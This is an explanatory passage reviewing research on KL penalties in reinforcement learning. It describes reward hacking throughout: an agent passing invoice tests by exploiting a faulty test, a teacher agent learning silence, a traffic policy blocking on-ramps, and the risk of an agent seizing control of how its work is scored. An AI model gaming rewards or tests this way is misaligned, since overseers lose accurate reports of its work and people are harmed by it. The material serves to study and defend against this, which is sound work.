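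Suppose a trusted bookkeeper never deletes scanned invoices, and a reference model that learned from bookkeepers deletes them in one attempt out of 1,000. The model predicts the bookkeeper very well, since KL(trusted‖reference) is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the reference model has a KL(policy‖reference) of zero, but its KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite because it sometimes deletes invoices and the bookkeeper never does.

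Training a predictor reduces KL(trusted‖reference), which barely penalises it for giving a little probability to things that people never do. In a new situation, a good predictor should also leave some probability on strange behaviour, because it has no evidence against such behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then find that behaviour and make it common.

The divergence this adds does not keep growing with the length of the task. Suppose an unusual event occurs, and the reference model gives a probability of 1/1024 to the possibility that the person will answer every later request with an empty file. For a policy that always does this,

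KL(policy‖reference) ≤ ln 1024 = 6.93 nats

however many requests follow. The reference model gives the whole sequence of empty files a probability of at least 1/1024, so the log-ratio cannot exceed ln 1024. The next table shows how the cost falls from turn to turn if a person who is behaving normally returns an empty file 1% of the time.

| Turn | Weight on "always returns an empty file" | Reference model's probability of an empty file | Cost (nats) |
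|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.098 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 5 to 30 | Over 0.9999 | Over 0.9999 | Under 0.0001 in total |

The KL divergence falls because each empty file in the transcript makes another more likely under the reference model. If that probability stayed at 1%, the KL divergence over the same 30 turns would total 138 nats.

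A total divergence of 6.93 nats is less than the 12 nats of the ordinary 30-turn attempt in the earlier example. The KL penalty reduces the reward by 0.28 with β = 0.04 and by 0.007 with β = 0.001. Over 6,000 tokens, the divergence averages 0.0012 nats per token, which would barely be visible on a chart of that average. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence.

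### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It covers every explanation of the data that a computer program could express and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the program's size in bits, so shorter explanations start with more weight.

Take any program that predicts how the trusted people behave, and add an exception: after event E, do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. Let the exception add Δ bits. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far, and no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The modified programs therefore keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. Once E happens, a policy that follows the exception diverges from the predictor by at most

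Δ · ln 2 nats

With Δ = 10, this gives the 6.93 nats in the example. Δ depends mainly on how hard it is to describe the event and the reward function. It does not depend on how long the task lasts or how safely the trusted people behave. More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and the proof shows that this effect grows extremely slowly.

The result matters only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent can get it only by taking control of how people score its work. The agent must also be capable of finding such a strategy. The theorem shows that a policy can get nearly maximal reward while staying close to the reference model, but it doesn't show that training will reach such a policy.

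However, a program that searches for reward-maximising behaviour could easily add 100 bits. The bound would then be 69 nats, which is too loose to show that a 12-nat budget fails. If the reference model gave the behaviour a probability of only 2^(−100), ordinary exploration would also never sample it. Developers also often start agent training from a model that has already learned to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This can make known bad actions less likely, but it may do little in situations that nobody anticipated.

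### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether a real language model has this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model without chat training, wrote the student's replies and served as the reference model. A classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token episode.

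The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed β. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent had found a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then built a KL budget into the policy network so that the total divergence over an episode could not exceed 10 or 20 nats. Unlike most constraints used in training, this one would still apply when the agent runs after training.

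With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student tended to say nothing back, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it still used almost the whole budget moving towards it. In both cases, the first few responses accounted for much of the divergence, as in the table of empty files. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

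If a policy always does something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations, its KL divergence from the reference model is 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent, which behaved this way, was further from real people than from the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

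The experiment supports part of the theory. A simple, unhelpful pattern required little divergence from the reference model, and reinforcement learning found it under a fairly tight KL budget. But the theorem concerns behaviour that is easy to describe because it maximises reward, and silence is easy to describe whether or not it does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this part of the theory, and that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. They also discarded one of four 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

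### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

The paper's title describes ordinary KL regularisation, under which the agent shouldn't do anything the trusted person wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do", which rules out any action the person might never take.

Their reference model keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour. It gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any of them. If two explanations of the bookkeeper's behaviour remain plausible, for example, each action gets the lower of its two probabilities. The results can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks for help.

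| | Check | Finish | Delete the invoices | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | |
| Second explanation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | 0.445 | 0.005 | |
| Lowest probability | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.11 |

An agent that always deletes the invoices diverges by 5.3 nats at this choice if the reference uses the average probability, and by an infinite amount if it uses the lowest. If one of the retained explanations is correct, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the real person does, so any KL budget measured from the cautious model is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person.

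The drawback is that someone must answer the agent's questions. The theory implies that requests for help become rare over time. In practice, training would have to avoid rewarding needless requests, or the agent might ask every time, much as Che and colleagues' models learned to abstain. A larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this model for realistic tasks. An ensemble could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because every model in the ensemble might miss the correct explanation.

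They do not recommend replacing KL with total variation. They prove that under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted person. As with DPPO's threshold, a limit of 0.1 would let an agent do something 10% of the time that the person never does, whereas a finite KL budget would forbid it.

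### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail even when the reference model is entirely trustworthy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. They show that the penalty's effect depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Financial returns are a common example. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, extreme values become rare much faster.

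Suppose the reference model's measured reward is heavy-tailed. Take all outputs with a reward above t and raise their combined probability to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. These outputs now contribute at least c to the average reward, because each one is worth more than t. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln [ (c/t) / tail(t) ]

where tail(t) is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. As t grows, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence approaches zero while the gain in reward remains. The table uses c = 10. In the heavy-tailed case tail(t) is 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case it is e^(−t).

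| Threshold t | Policy exceeds it | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% of the time | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The average measured reward rises by about 10 or more in every row. In the last row, the policy with the heavy tail behaves differently from the reference model in only one attempt in a million. If true value is light-tailed, its average can have changed very little. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

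The earlier formula for the optimal policy does not work here either, because its sum Z is infinite for every β. No policy is optimal, however large β is.

The penalty can work when the error and the true value are both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the two are also independent and true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises the average true value without limit. For example, if both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 4 nats from the reference model and raises the average of each by 2, so half of the measured improvement is real. The reward in this example grows with the square root of the divergence, the pattern that Bai and colleagues observed.

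### How likely extreme errors are

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a language model writes.

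Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem requires far larger gains from far less divergence. A more powerful search might find a worse case, and the tests covered only two models.

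The results do not explain the over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since light-tailed, independent errors should not make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent. For instance, a reward model may overrate text with features that people dislike. Selecting for a high score then favours those features, and a KL penalty cannot separate them from real improvements.

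Adapting β to reach a target KL does not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploits are. With the KL held constant, the policy can make exploits more extreme only by using them less often or lowering quality. Once the measured reward is large, the policy loses less by lowering quality. They therefore think true value would probably end up near the reference model's level. This is an informal argument from a toy model, and they say that ordinary training with a fixed β may never find the low-KL policies in the theorem.

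For many agents, the most effective solution is to bound the reward. If a test script returns only 0 or 1, an exploit that occurs in one attempt out of 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the average reward. GRPO's rescaling gives some protection even without a bound, since a single outlier among 32 attempts gets an advantage of at most about 5.6, however large its reward. Bounds can cause errors where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped would have no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one.

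Bounding the reward also does not make the penalty separate honest successes from false ones. Suppose the reference model passes the invoice tests honestly 20% of the time and by exploiting a faulty test 5% of the time. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy passes 90% of the time, and one pass in five is still an exploit. Exploits rise from 5% to 18% of attempts, even though the policy diverges from the reference model by less than one nat.

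The proof for language models also assumes that each token simply extends the text and that the reward depends only on the final text. An agent's environment can respond unpredictably, so that version of the theorem does not directly cover agents.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

The usual penalty compares the two models' choices in each situation but does not account for the consequences of those choices. Suppose the invoice agent sometimes leaves a temporary copy of the scans on a shared disk. The reference model does so on 10% of turns and the trained policy on 20%, which adds only 0.044 nats of KL divergence per turn. If eight copies are enough to fill the disk and stop other people's work, the probability of this happening within 30 turns is 0.8% with the reference model and 24% with the trained policy.

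*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. In the paper's example, a program controls the insulin supply of a simulated diabetes patient, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the original policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

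Under one definition, a reward is a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the states that a base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while other cars wait indefinitely.

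Let r be the correlation, and measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of the probability ratio minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.38. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

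Chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference model much more heavily than KL does. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in KL and 999 in χ². In the first row of the heavy-tailed example, the KL was 0.15 nats, while χ² would be about 100,000. This suggests that changing the type of divergence could matter as much as changing what it measures. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to a KL penalty on states.

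Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on penalties based only on differences in action probabilities. For KL and a broad family of related divergences, however the penalty is scaled, there is some environment in which a policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward.

### What penalising states achieved

The probability of reaching a state usually can't be calculated directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it during training. A second network learns to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. Its output approximates the log-ratio of the state-action probabilities under the two policies, and they use it to compute a penalty that they subtract from the reward.

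They tested four simulated multi-step tasks, including traffic and insulin. In the third, a policy set pandemic lockdown rules, and its reward ignored political costs. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes but also earned reward for standing where all the plants appeared to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
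|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented the disasters seen without a penalty. But in the pandemic and insulin tasks it did so by keeping the policy roughly as good as the base policy, whereas penalising states allowed real improvement. Each figure uses the coefficient that gave the best true reward, and a developer who knows only the proxy could not choose it that way, although penalties on states also worked over a wider range of coefficients.

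Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot, for which the two kinds of penalty are the same because each conversation has a single turn. Its true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

The case against penalties on actions is weaker when developers add up the divergence over a whole trajectory. By the chain rule, the KL between the states that two policies reach cannot exceed the KL between their trajectories. In the disk example, the total over 30 turns is 1.33 nats, and the divergence in whether the disk fills up is 0.62 nats. A tight enough limit on the total would therefore limit the damage. But the total would also be 1.33 nats if the agent saved its copies in a folder that empties after every turn. The penalty is the same for both habits, so a limit strict enough to prevent the harmful one also prevents the harmless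 one.

To use the idea on language model agents, we have to decide what counts as a state. If it is the full transcript, any difference in wording produces a different state. A more useful description might list the files that exist, the messages sent and the permissions changed, but the penalty would not cover a harmful effect missing from the list. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that use tools, but did not test such agents.

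Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the original guarantee weak and train against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For a proxy gain of p, the worst case is

r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

In the example with a χ² of 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.38. Liu and colleagues' method optimises worst-case reward, and they report that it achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five environments. They also report more consistent results when the correlation varied.

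Neither guarantee covers states that the base policy never visits. The proxy's correlation with the true reward gives no information about those states, and Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward there could be arbitrarily low. This seriously limits the guarantees for an agent trained to solve problems that its reference model cannot.

### Can a cautious start make later training worse?

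In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that staying close to a reference model in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They first trained Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference model. They then trained each resulting model on its own answers to school mathematics problems, with rewards from three small reward models, and tracked its actual accuracy.

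Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the learned reward was higher, relative to its starting value, than accuracy was relative to its own. It rose from 31 at β = 0.31 to 43 at β = 1.00 and 146 at β = 2.38. They attribute this to a larger β making the policy less random, which leaves later training with fewer ways to improve and more incentive to exploit errors.

The evidence for this is poor. The second-stage penalty coefficient also increased with β, so the experiment changed two things at once. The models' entropies after the first stage were almost identical, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's proof implies that a larger β should raise entropy, not lower it. With only three values of β, a perfectly increasing order would occur by chance one time in six.

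The damage measure is also unreliable. The gap between relative reward and relative accuracy was mostly negative, and in the run with the smallest β it reached about −3 million. The formula would give this value if accuracy rose from exactly zero to about 36%, because the program divides by a tiny constant when the starting accuracy is zero. The measure counts negative gaps as zero, so such a run would appear to have little reward hacking however the learned reward changed. A convincing test would use the same second-stage penalty for every model, compare plain accuracy and repeat each run several times.
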